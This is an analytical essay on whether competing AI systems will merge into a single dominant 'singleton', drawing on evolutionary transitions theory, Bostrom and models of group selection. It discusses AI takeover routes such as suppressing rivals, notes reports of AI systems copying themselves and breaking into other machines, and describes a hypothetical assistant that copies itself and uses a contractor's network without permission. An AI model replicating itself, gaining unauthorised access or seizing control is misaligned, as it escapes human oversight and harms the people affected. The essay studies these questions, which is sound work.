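# Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that competing AI systems will merge into a singleton

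## The argument that competing AI systems will merge into one

A major evolutionary transition is a change after which units that once reproduced independently reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The origin of mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a human cell's energy, is a standard example. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria. Well over a billion years ago, one lineage came to live inside another microbe, and the two have reproduced together ever since. Mitochondria still carry a remnant of bacterial DNA, but they cannot live outside the cell.

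Animals have a similar origin. Their ancestors were single cells that fed and divided independently. Then cells began to stay together after dividing, and over many generations they specialised, until the genes of a liver or nerve cell could reach the next generation only through the body's eggs and sperm. Some insects later made a further transition, from individuals to colonies. The ancestors of honeybees lived alone and raised their own young. In a modern hive, one queen lays nearly all the eggs, the workers raise her offspring, and the colony reproduces by swarming, which splits it in two.

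The convergence argument is the claim that competing AI systems will merge into one top-level agent, as cells and insects that had lived apart merged into single organisms, or something close to them. The result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, roughly a world order with only one decision-making agency at the highest level. Whether the claim is right depends partly on what happened in biology and partly on whether AI systems are in a similar position to those cells and insects.

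### The major transitions

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They wanted to explain why some lineages became much more complex over 3.5 billion years, and proposed that the increase may have come in a few large steps, each changing how living things store and pass on information. They listed eight. Szathmáry's *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) cut the list to seven. He treated the packaging of genes into compartments and their linking into chromosomes as phases of one transition, stopped counting the origin of sex separately, and added the origin of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae.

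| Transition | What came together | What changed in heredity |
|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Self-copying molecules, first on rock surfaces and then in compartments | Cells enclose their genes |
| Genetic code and translation | Networks of cooperating molecules | Genes specify proteins by means of a code |
| Eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus) | A host microbe and the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria | One genome works across several compartments |
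| Plastids | A eukaryotic cell and a photosynthetic microbe | Plastid genes move to the nucleus |
| Multicellular plants, animals and fungi | Cells of the same kind | Cells with the same genes pass on different states |
| Eusocial animal societies, such as bee colonies | Multicellular animals | Signalling and social learning |
| Societies with natural language | Humans, many of them not kin | Language with complex syntax |

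These transitions vary, and Szathmáry notes that nobody ever claimed they all share all the common features. He adopts the biologist David Queller's distinction between two types. In an *egalitarian* transition, units of different kinds join and complement each other, as the mitochondrion's ancestor and its host did. In a *fraternal* transition, units of the same kind stay together, benefit at first from size alone, and only later divide the labour, as the cells of animals did.

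It matters for the convergence argument how many of the seven transitions were mergers. Some, most obviously the genetic code, are listed mainly because of the last column. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the microbiologist Paul Rainey sets apart the transitions that produced a new, clearly defined unit on which natural selection acts. His examples are genes forming chromosomes, two microbes forming the eukaryotic cell, cells forming bodies and animals forming colonies. He thinks it "challenging, but not impossible" to put human societies in that class. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he raises the possibility that a transition can also begin within one lineage, from parts that the lineage itself generates, in which case no separate entities merge. That leaves perhaps four kinds of event as precedents for merger. Several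 of them happened more than once, in different lineages, but the record is shorter than the usual count of eight transitions suggests.

### Four premises

No author seems to have set out the whole argument, from cells to a single AI, as something to be believed. It has to be reconstructed from pieces that different people supply, and the pieces fit together roughly like this:

1. Fusion has happened repeatedly in the history of life.
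2. Its cause is general: groups that cooperate beat rivals that are disunited.
3. AI systems face the same cause, and copying and communication are cheaper for them than they ever were for cells or insects.
4. Fusion goes on until no rival is left.

If all four premises hold, competing AI systems end up as one agent. The first premise comes from biologists and is not seriously disputed, except on how to count the transitions.

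The second also has a source in biology, though in a weaker form. Szathmáry regards synergy, where two or more units together achieve something that the same number of isolated units cannot, as one of the crucial driving forces. But he says that division of labour makes the larger unit more efficient "under certain conditions", and he repeats the 1995 view that synergy alone is probably not enough. The parts can still gain by exploiting one another, so they usually need to be related as well. In biology, then, cooperation succeeds when the parts gain from it and cannot easily cheat. The claim that cooperating groups win leaves out these conditions, which one would want to check in the case of AI.

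In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Thore Schönfeldt, a cognitive scientist at the University of Vienna, sees "no reason to think" that major evolutionary transitions are limited to biological life. Schönfeldt grants, however, that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could become subject to one. The lack of a known obstacle leaves open whether AI systems meet the conditions for one.

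The AI researcher Beren Millidge illustrated the third premise in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge asks why the ancient Egyptians did not end up ruling the world, given that conquered land yields the resources to conquer more. His answer is that coordination is difficult. A pharaoh cannot lead every campaign, so he appoints a general, who may decide that he would make a better pharaoh, and the officials who collect the taxes may keep them. An AI, Millidge argues, could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in constant contact with it. It could pass its internal states directly to another system, whereas humans have to put everything into words, and it could inspect another system's code for signs of betrayal. Without the obstacles that kept empires small, minds might grow as bodies did when single-celled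 organisms evolved into animals.

Parts of this argument are older. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, pointed out that human minds running as software could copy themselves almost instantly, without a childhood, so their population might double in days or less. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argued that groups of such emulated minds could become superorganisms whose internal coordination might override human values or help solve global coordination problems.

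The argument has two gaps. First, easy communication helps AI systems merge, but it also helps them trade, hire one another and keep agreements while remaining separate, and the list of advantages doesn't show which effect is larger. Second, selection drives fusion in biology by acting on things that reproduce, vary and compete, and it is disputed how far AI systems do this. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other machines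 to do so, but conceded that this is not yet a result of evolution. As long as humans decide which systems reproduce, any pressure on AI systems to fuse has to act through the choices of the companies and governments that run them.

Biology supports the fourth premise least. None of the transitions ended with a single organism. Hives compete with other hives and animals with other animals, and Szathmáry remarks that one can still regard the earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells without a nucleus that were there at the start. Millidge offers some support from outside biology, suggesting that a singleton may be a "fixed point", a state the world can enter but not leave, so the world becomes more likely to be in it over time.

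The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and a little arithmetic shows how far that is. Suppose the chance of falling into a singleton is 1 per cent in every century. The chance of having escaped it is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each century, which comes to about 37 per cent after a hundred centuries and under 1 per cent after five hundred. But suppose instead that the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, perhaps because the rival powers spread out or learn to guard against it. Then the world stays out of the singleton for ever with a probability of about 98 per cent. Both cases have a trap with no exit. What differs is whether the danger of falling in persists, and that takes separate evidence. (One also has to show that there really is no exit.)

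Millidge does not claim to have shown either thing. He calls this part of the talk speculative and says only that perhaps we "always end up at a singleton". He also offers an alternative from biology, slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse to live separately again. Earlier in the talk he explains why nature has produced no single all-conquering organism. The talk is the nearest thing to a full statement of the convergence argument, and it contains all four premises, but he hedges the last.

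A different argument is also easy to mistake for the fourth premise. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, one devoted to pleasing its human population and the other to acquiring resources and technology. The second grows stronger and might take over the first. Such takeovers could reduce the number of powers, perhaps to one, but a victor that has destroyed its rivals has not merged with them, so the mitochondrion is not a precedent for this outcome.

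### Possible, likely, inevitable

People who discuss the convergence argument often switch, without saying so, between claiming that competing AI systems might merge into one, that they probably will, and that they must.

The claim that competing AI systems could merge needs little support. If other kinds of competitors have merged, and nobody can name an obstacle specific to AI, then it is fair to call a merger possible. According to the notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, the book's author, physicist Max Tegmark, thinks technology is now advanced enough that a world with one power at the top would "probably" be stable, in the sense that no party could do better by breaking away alone. His claim is about whether a single power would last once it existed, not how likely one is to arise.

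Showing that a merger is likely, and not just possible, requires knowing how often units that could have fused did so. The table of transitions lists only successes, so it can't be used to estimate that rate. A hundred more examples of fusion would not help if fusion had failed to happen on a million other occasions. The biological cases also don't show what is likely among AI systems unless the conditions are similar, so the gaps in the third premise matter here too.

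The claim that a singleton is inevitable covers every path the future could take, so one possible path with a lasting arrangement of several powers would refute it. The writer Brian Christian posed the question *Is the unipolar future of a "singleton" the inevitable destiny of intelligent life?* for the website Edge, but did not answer it. Evidence that a single power is likely, even very likely, does not bear on whether the alternatives are possible. Someone who puts the odds of a singleton at nine in ten may have good reason to spend their whole career on the remaining possibility, but they would have no such reason if they thought a singleton was inevitable.

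### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

People who expect a single power most often have Bostrom in mind, and he defends the middle-strength version of the claim. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) states the singleton hypothesis, which is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not".

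He extrapolates from political history, in which humans have gone from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and lately to multinational organisations and regional alliances. The paper does not mention cells or insect colonies. He then describes some ways a singleton might form. Surveillance, lie detection and AI could make central control easier, though cryptography could make it harder. One agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and stop everyone else from catching up. Or support for a singleton might grow because the world needs one to prevent problems such as arms races, perhaps after a catastrophe; he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

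Bostrom's "more likely than not" is his estimate for a singleton of any kind, so it can't serve as the probability that competing AI systems will merge. His singleton can be a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, and neither requires two AI systems to merge. If an AI has the decisive lead, it wins by suppressing its rivals. A merger is one of several ways his hypothesis could come true, so it must be less likely than the hypothesis as a whole, possibly much less.

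The earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, comes closer to biology. In it, Bostrom describes a trend, on both geological and historical timescales, towards complexity, knowledge, consciousness and "coordinated goal-directed organization", but warns against relying on it. Even if 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arises lost it before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of progress. We should therefore expect to see a record like ours whether such progress is nearly inevitable or a fluke. The same problem applies to the first premise for the transitions in our own ancestry, such as the complex cell and the multicellular body, since without them nobody would be here to count them. It does not apply to honeybee colonies, because our existence did not depend on them.

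Near the end of that paper, Bostrom supports his prediction of a singleton with only the second half of the trend, the growing scope of human coordination and political integration. "If this trend continues," he writes, "the logical culmination is a singleton." He wants a singleton as a means of controlling competition, whereas the convergence argument expects competition to produce one. He fears that unchecked competition would favour beings without consciousness or joy. He allows that a war among many agents might end in one permanent alliance, which would be a kind of singleton, but he regards war as a damaging and indirect way to reach one.

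His extrapolation depends entirely on the "if", and a trend towards larger units can exist without anything driving it. Szathmáry mentions a null hypothesis for the growth of complexity in evolution that shows how. Living things cannot be simpler than some minimum. If lineages drift at random, some becoming simpler and some more complex, average complexity rises over time because none can fall below that minimum. The same could be true of the size of societies, which cannot get much smaller than a family. Under such drift the largest units would keep getting larger, but nothing would make the small ones disappear.

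## Why a biological individual is not yet a singleton

Even if some force stronger than drift does push living things into ever larger units, the largest unit would become a singleton only if every other unit disappeared or came under its control. Something can be a biological individual without being a singleton, or the reverse, because the first depends on how its parts relate to one another and the second on how it relates to everyone else.

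### The two definitions

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use two tests for whether a group has become a new individual. Its members must have lost the ability to reproduce independently, and they must have so little conflict with one another that the group behaves like a single organism. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants pass both tests, and humans fail both. Some species pass only one. Certain social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without workers and soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, but 5 to 14 per cent of them compete to become queens, which reduces the colony's labour.

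Both tests concern relations within the group. West and colleagues give the example of a male lion. Its cells form one organism because they depend on each other, even though the lion needs a lioness to breed with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras. An individual can be weak, short-lived and vulnerable to its neighbours.

Bostrom defines a singleton by its power. The single agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. His examples include a world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity can threaten, and a human mind that takes over the world after being copied into a computer and enhanced.

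Bostrom also allows for singletons with no headquarters. If every advanced culture came to hold basically the same values, those values and the people holding them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. The universal moral code he describes could spread by telling its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people had joined, and could tell who was complying, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join too. He would call the result a singleton if the code was detailed enough to coordinate action across world society. At the other extreme, LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Singleton* notes that a singleton might wipe out civilisation on coming to power, leaving one agent and nobody to govern.

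| | Biological individual | Singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of the parts | They cannot reproduce outside the whole | Not required |
| Conflict among the parts | Almost none | Any amount that cannot threaten the top |
| Rivals of the same kind | Usually many | None within reach |
| Control of the surroundings | Not required | Required |
| Offspring | More individuals like itself | Not required, and dangerous if they become independent |

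Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A democracy's citizens may strike, sue each other and vote the government out, as long as none of this can bring down the order itself. An animal needs almost complete agreement among its cells to be an individual, but that agreement need not be secure. Mutations can set some cells against the rest, and the animal may die of cancer.

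A leaf-cutter ant colony is an individual but not a singleton, because it competes with neighboring colonies for leaves. A world republic would be a singleton but not an individual, because its citizens could have children and carry on if it collapsed. A single machine that had no rivals, and whose parts could not work separately, might be both. A present-day state is neither, since its citizens are not fused and it competes with other states.

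The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are described in terms of levels. The LessWrong entry presents the singleton hypothesis as continuing a trend towards higher levels of organisation "in the history of life and humanity". In biology, one level is higher than another because it contains it, as a colony contains ants and an ant contains cells. Bostrom's "highest level" refers to who can overrule whom. Evolution can keep adding levels of containment without ever producing an agent that can overrule all the others.

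### From larger units to one unit

Every known major transition has left many rival individuals. A human body has trillions of cells, and more than eight billion such bodies are alive today. Nobody seems to have counted ant colonies, but ants probably number in the quadrillions, so there would be billions of colonies even if each had a million members, which is far more than most have.

The reason is that the new individuals reproduce. Take a pond that can feed a million cells. While the cells live alone, the pond holds a million competitors. If they evolve into bodies of a thousand cells each, it holds a thousand bodies, and whenever one dies it leaves food for another. In general, a habitat that can feed *K* cells has room for about *K*/*s* bodies of *s* cells. Larger bodies mean fewer bodies, but the number reaches one only when *s* equals *K*, so that a single body consumes everything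 the habitat provides. (The formula is crude. Large animals need less food per cell than small ones, which leaves room for more of them.)

According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection stops acting on the parts separately after a transition and acts on the new whole instead. But selection among wholes requires several of them, which must differ and leave different numbers of offspring. Because the theory explains new individuals by competition among many of them, it gives no reason to expect only one.

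One can also take the major evolutionary transitions seriously without concluding that AI systems will merge into one. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) interpret the transitions as a series of social events and suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

The fourth premise of the convergence argument, that fusion continues until no rival is left, therefore needs other support. The premise must also rule out new powers appearing afterwards.

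The planet's finite size is not enough reason to expect competing AI systems to merge until only one is left. All the major transitions happened on this same finite planet, and there are still many separate organisms, because a limit on resources caps the total amount of life without determining how many organisms it is divided into. Limited resources do make competition harsher, since in a full habitat one competitor can grow only at the expense of another. The planet may also be the wrong boundary. Bostrom says that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth, whereas several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. So if an AI system could leave and set up independently within reach of Earth, controlling Earth would not make another system a singleton.

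Winner-take-all competition looks more promising. Suppose one AI power grows by 10 per cent a year and its rival by 8 per cent. The ratio between them increases about sixfold in a century and nearly ten-thousandfold in five centuries. If both need the same limited resources and the advantage lasts that long, the rival will eventually dwindle to nothing. These are big conditions, and even if they hold, the winner is a lineage, which can consist of many agents. Several human species once lived on Earth at the same time. Only ours is left, and it now consists of more than eight billion people divided among nearly two hundred states. For an AI lineage to become a singleton, its members would have to stay united after they had won, perhaps because they were copies with the same goals.

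The remaining possible route to a singleton is for a power with a decisive lead to deliberately suppress its rivals. This would be enough, because the ability to prevent threats is part of what makes something a singleton. Biology offers only a partial parallel. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, so effectively that workers gain almost nothing by trying to reproduce, but they do this only within their own hive. West and colleagues also say that complete repression of competition is hard to evolve even inside a group, because the benefit of more repression tends to level off. A planner who could foresee a future rival might suppress competition much further than natural selection would.

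But suppression is then a claim about strategy. It needs evidence on whether one actor is likely to gain such a lead, could detect every rival in time, and would want to suppress them, and the history of cells and insects provides none.

### What counts as one AI

AI systems are harder to count than hives. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses a common definition of a biological individual, which requires it to be stable and physically discrete. AI systems often meet neither requirement. A single conversation with a chatbot can move between chips in different parts of the world, and the copy of the model that conducted it may be gone a minute later.

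Variengien (2026) points out in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* that people use "an AI" in at least three ways. They often mean a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, as in "Fable 5.2 is very smart". Sometimes they mean one running copy, together with the software that lets it act, as in "my Codex just finished the app". They can also mean a persona that several models share, as in "Claude hedges too often".

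Variengien thinks all three are too close to the computing machinery to help us much in understanding how groups of copies act in the world, such as what exactly has taken over if an AI takes over, or who signs if we make a deal with one. Variengien suggests treating a group of copies that act together as we treat human organisations, which range from freelancers to nation states and social movements. We can already discuss an organisation's power or values, and bargain with it, without first deciding which employee is "really" the company.

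Depending on the unit we count, there can be thousands of poles, meaning independent powers, or only one. Imagine that three companies sell four models between them. One company sells a large and a small model with the same persona, and the other two sell one model each. A thousand competing customers each run a team of fifty copies to look after their business. Then either every customer switches to the same model, or a single owner takes over all the teams and runs them as one, still using all four models.

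| Unit | At the start | Everyone uses one model | One owner takes over every team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Personas | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Running copies | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Organisations of copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If everyone bought the same model, a count of distinct sets of weights would show convergence even though a thousand teams were still undercutting one another. A count of organisations would show convergence only after one of them had taken over the rest. A count of copies would show neither change. I think the count of organisations is the most useful of the three here, because it tracks who is working against whom. But even a count of one would not establish a singleton, because the remaining organisation would not be supreme if a government could still seize its computers.

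One set of weights can also support more than one persona. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of the helpful Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. The essay takes its name from Pando, a stand of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. If one trunk is cut down, the others stay standing, so each seems to be a separate tree, yet by some estimates the whole is the largest organism on Earth. Whether Pando counts as one organism or many depends on why one is asking.

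The question has practical consequences for AI because many safety proposals set AI systems to check each other as if they were opponents in a game. *The Pando Problem* notes that what game theory predicts "depends heavily on how you identify the players". Its example is a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fight. A real contest is hard to get because each hand has too much information about the other. Two copies of one model might be separate players or more like two hands, and you can't tell which by counting the copies.

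In an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List says that to count as an agent in its own right, a collection must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. The Roman Catholic Church passes this test, but a crowd walking through a square does not. The test rules out loose swarms, but it does not settle how many agents there are, because a company and each of its employees can all pass, so the agents overlap. To identify a singleton, one must also ask which of the overlapping agents has final authority.

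Lawyers will need to draw these boundaries too. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in models from other companies. Together, the systems end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is then unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent, because they began identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

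Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the money and computing power its AI managers needed, so they would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of resources. In time, each surviving company should behave like one agent with a consistent set of goals.

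This is a plausible account of how AI systems might become larger and more unified agents, but it has the same gap as the biology. Competition among the companies makes each one more coherent, yet nothing in the mechanism reduces their number to one. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a similar outcome at a larger scale, in which a few platforms govern their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between them. Such a world might contain billions of running copies, but it would be multipolar, with only a handful of powers when counted by who can overrule whom.

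## How competition between groups turns many units into one

The second premise of the convergence argument is that cooperative groups beat disunited rivals. In nature, the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. When members of a group help one another, a member that accepts help and gives none will, other things being equal, leave more offspring than the rest, and its descendants will gradually take over the group. A theory of how separate units become one organism has to explain what prevents this.

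### Forming a group

West and colleagues divide a major transition into two steps. Units first form a cooperative group, which then becomes an integrated whole. The first step requires some benefit from cooperating. Cells that clump together can escape predators, or waste less of the useful substances they release. Insects that nest together can defend a food supply, or keep raising the young if a parent dies.

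It also requires some way for the benefit to come back to the cooperator or its relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton captured the case of relatives in a short inequality in 1964. Natural selection favours helping when

*rB* − *C* > 0

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is how closely the two are related: 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three more. Between full siblings the sum is 3/2 − 1, which is positive, so helping spreads. Between half-siblings it is 3/4 − 1, and helping dies out. Relatedness matters because a gene that causes helping can spread through the recipient's offspring as well as the helper's, but only if the recipient carries it too.

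Most animals begin life as a single cell, so their cells are almost genetically identical, and a liver cell that never reproduces loses nothing by helping the eggs and sperm. Permanent multicellular life has evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. Cells that gather from different places, as slime mould cells do, have produced only bodies that can come apart again, even when the cells were close relatives. Similarly, permanent insect colonies evolved only where offspring stayed to help a parent that either mated for life with one partner or reproduced without sex.

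One might expect a big enough benefit to make up for low relatedness. West and colleagues say that it can't, at least for a major transition. Hamilton's rule settles whether helping pays, but a group can consist of willing helpers who still disagree about whose offspring to raise. A worker is related by 1/2 to her own offspring and to her full siblings, so she gains nothing by replacing one with the other. If her mother mates with many males, most of the brood are half-siblings, and the worker would gain by slipping in an egg of her own, however productive the colony is. (Ants, bees and wasps determine sex in a way that complicates these figures.)

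Even a family of full siblings is less united than a body. The biologist Andrew Bourke points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that potential conflict over who will replace the founding queen existed from the beginning of insect societies. A daughter who takes over raises her own offspring, while her sisters raise nieces and nephews. The cells of a young animal have no similar conflict because their relatedness to one another is 1.

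### Turning the group into a whole

In the second step, the members begin to specialise. Selection favours this when effort on a task brings accelerating returns, or when two tasks interfere with each other. In some cyanobacteria, for instance, some cells photosynthesise and others take nitrogen from the air, because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen.

Specialists have to coordinate, which requires signals that others can trust. Signals stay honest if faking them is impossible or harms the sender, or if sender and receiver benefit from the same outcome. In experiments on bacteria that use chemical signals to coordinate, selection favoured signalling when the bacteria were close relatives and worked against it when they were not.

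Extreme specialisation then makes the members depend on one another. In some termites, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer breed. West and colleagues found almost no research on why such abilities disappear, though chance seems to play a part. Bacteria living inside a host often form small populations without sex, which can lose mildly useful genes by chance. If the host evolves to take over the lost functions, neither can live alone. Parts can therefore become inseparable even if separating was never a disadvantage.

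The last requirement is that conflict almost vanishes, through shared interests or policing. Partners of different species cannot rely on being related, but the ancestors of mitochondria came to be inherited when their host cell divided, so they could multiply only if their host did. Other partnerships depend on sanctions. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. These arrangements can keep unrelated partners cooperating for a very long time, but neither has produced a new individual. Rewards and penalties might also allow AI systems to work together without merging.

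### Selection between groups and within them

So far the cheats have lost because relatedness or policing stopped them. One can also put the contest between cheating and cooperation in terms of groups. George Price, who developed a general equation for natural selection in 1970, showed two years later how to divide selection into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them. For groups of equal size, whose members' offspring are just like their parents, the equation is

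*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)]

Here *z* is a member's trait, such as 1 for cooperating and 0 for not, and *w* is its fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* in each group. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. In words, mean fitness times the change in the average trait equals the covariance of trait and fitness between groups plus their average covariance within groups.

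In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, but 80 per cent of A's members cooperate and 20 per cent of B's do. Each member has a fitness of 1 + *Z*, where *Z* is its group's share of cooperators, but cooperators lose 0.2. Everyone in a group therefore benefits from cooperation, whether or not they contribute to it.

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
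| Offspring per cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Offspring per member | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more of them grows much faster. Group A is 0.3 above the average in its share of cooperators and 0.24 above it in fitness. Group B is below the average by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.24, or +0.072. The within-group term is the effect of cooperating on a member's own fitness, −0.2, multiplied by the variance among members of each group, 0.8 × 0.2, which gives −0.032. The two terms add up to 0.040. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.40 gives a rise of 0.029 in the overall share of cooperators, from 50 to 52.9 per cent.

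Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Relatedness here can be measured as the share of the variation in cooperation that lies between the groups, which is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36. The benefit, for a group that goes from no cooperators to all cooperators, is 1, and the cost is 0.2, so *rB* − *C* is 0.16. Multiplying this by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.040 again. *Price's equation made clear* explains that selection among kin and selection among groups are two ways of describing one process. Most biologists accept this, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, though the number of dissenters has grown.

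The result depends heavily on how different the groups are. Suppose a third of each group, picked at random, swap places before anyone reproduces. A now has 60 per cent cooperators and B has 40 per cent. The between-group term shrinks to 0.008, the within-group term grows to −0.048, and cooperators fall from 50 to 47.1 per cent of the total, although the costs and benefits have not changed.

Time can have a similar effect. If the original groups keep growing without splitting or exchanging members, the share of cooperators climbs to about 60 per cent after five generations and then falls. By then group A holds 86 per cent of the population, so competition between the groups no longer makes up for cooperators' losses to cheats inside A. A single group has no between-group term. Cooperation lasts only if the groups keep dividing into new groups that differ from one another.

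The equation can also mislead, because its between-group term can be positive when selection only favours individual traits. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod gives the example of a herd of deer, some faster than others. If the herd divides at random, one group will happen to be faster on average and may survive better. The between-group term is then positive, although no deer has helped another and selection just favours fast deer. *Beyond formal equivalence* (2026) argues more generally that the two terms do not by themselves determine the level at which selection acts. Similarly, if one company's AI agents drive out another's, the cause may be that each agent is better at its job. That would favour better agents, but not more closely integrated ones.

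The spread of cooperators is not a major transition either, because selection still acts on the parts. In *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, the philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke (2014) sets a strict standard that would require selection within groups to fall to zero. That can happen if all the members of a group are alike, as they nearly are in a body that grows from one cell, or if policing gives them all the same chance of reproducing. Otherwise, cheats can still spread.

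Michod suggests tracking the shift from many units to one by estimating how fit a member would be if it left the group, since only selection on groups can lower that fitness. One of our cells would have practically no fitness on its own. By this measure most AI agents have hardly begun to merge, because a copy of a general-purpose model that works in a team can usually do much the same work alone.

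### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

The mechanism needs four things:

1. There must be many groups.
2. The groups must differ in ways that last from one generation to the next.
3. Groups must reproduce, or replace one another.
4. Mixing between groups must be limited.

In AI, a group might be a developer, a family of models that a developer releases in successive versions, or a fleet of agents that works for one owner.

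| | AI developers | Model families | Fleets of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many groups | Only a handful near the frontier | Few from the leading developers, many if modified versions count | Yes |
| Lasting differences | Yes | Yes | Small if the fleets run the same model |
| Reproduction or replacement | Companies replace one another but rarely reproduce | Developers replace old versions with new ones | Owners copy and close fleets as they like |
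| Limited mixing | Partly, though staff and ideas move around | Partly, though one model can learn from another's output | Only if owners keep them apart |

AI developers compete fiercely, but selection also requires reproduction. As Rainey remarks in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, businesses vary and compete but "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense". A successful company usually grows instead. Rainey thinks AI could change this. If a portable AI system stored all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and grow into a similar company. Markets could then favour the companies that most reliably produce descendants like themselves, and those companies would probably choose and keep the staff who complied best with the system. This would make AI and its human colleagues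 more like the parts of an organism, but the economy would contain many such organisms rather than a singleton.

Model families have the opposite problem. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but Rainey describes current systems of this kind as persisting "without descent". Where developers publish a model's weights, though, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this looks more like ecology than like animal breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that many people choosing for their own purposes are still breeders, as the farmers and dog owners of the past were. He adds that because their purposes vary, one type of AI is less likely to emerge everywhere, just as people have bred many types of dog. This last point is convincing, because scattered selection for different uses would push models apart even if he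 is wrong about who is doing the selecting.

Fleets of agents are the AI systems most like a body, because an owner can fill a fleet with copies of one model, which are at least as alike as the cells of an animal. But if rival fleets use the same model with the same instructions, the fleets don't differ from one another either. Both terms of the Price equation are then zero, so selection has no effect. Any differences have to come from the tools, instructions and organisation that each owner supplies, which other owners can imitate at any time.

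Mixing may not hold AI systems back, however. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents improve by rewriting their own code. In each round, the system picked two agents that solved many tasks and whose successes differed from those of their nearest rivals. Both then saw a shared record of what each had changed, tried and failed at, and each produced a modified successor. The comparison system kept the lines of descent separate, so an agent could learn only from its own history. After each system had produced about sixty agents, the best from the sharing system solved 71.0 per cent of a standard set of software problems, against 56.7 per cent for the comparison. On a second test, of programming in several languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

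In the earlier example, mixing harmed cooperation by erasing the differences between groups. Here it helped, because the agents were exchanging discoveries and had no offspring of their own to favour. Weng and colleagues call the group the "fundamental unit of evolution", but their system scores agents one at a time and admits each successor to the archive separately, so there is little selection between groups in Price's sense. The experiment shows that agents can improve by pooling knowledge while remaining separate.

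### Where design can replace selection

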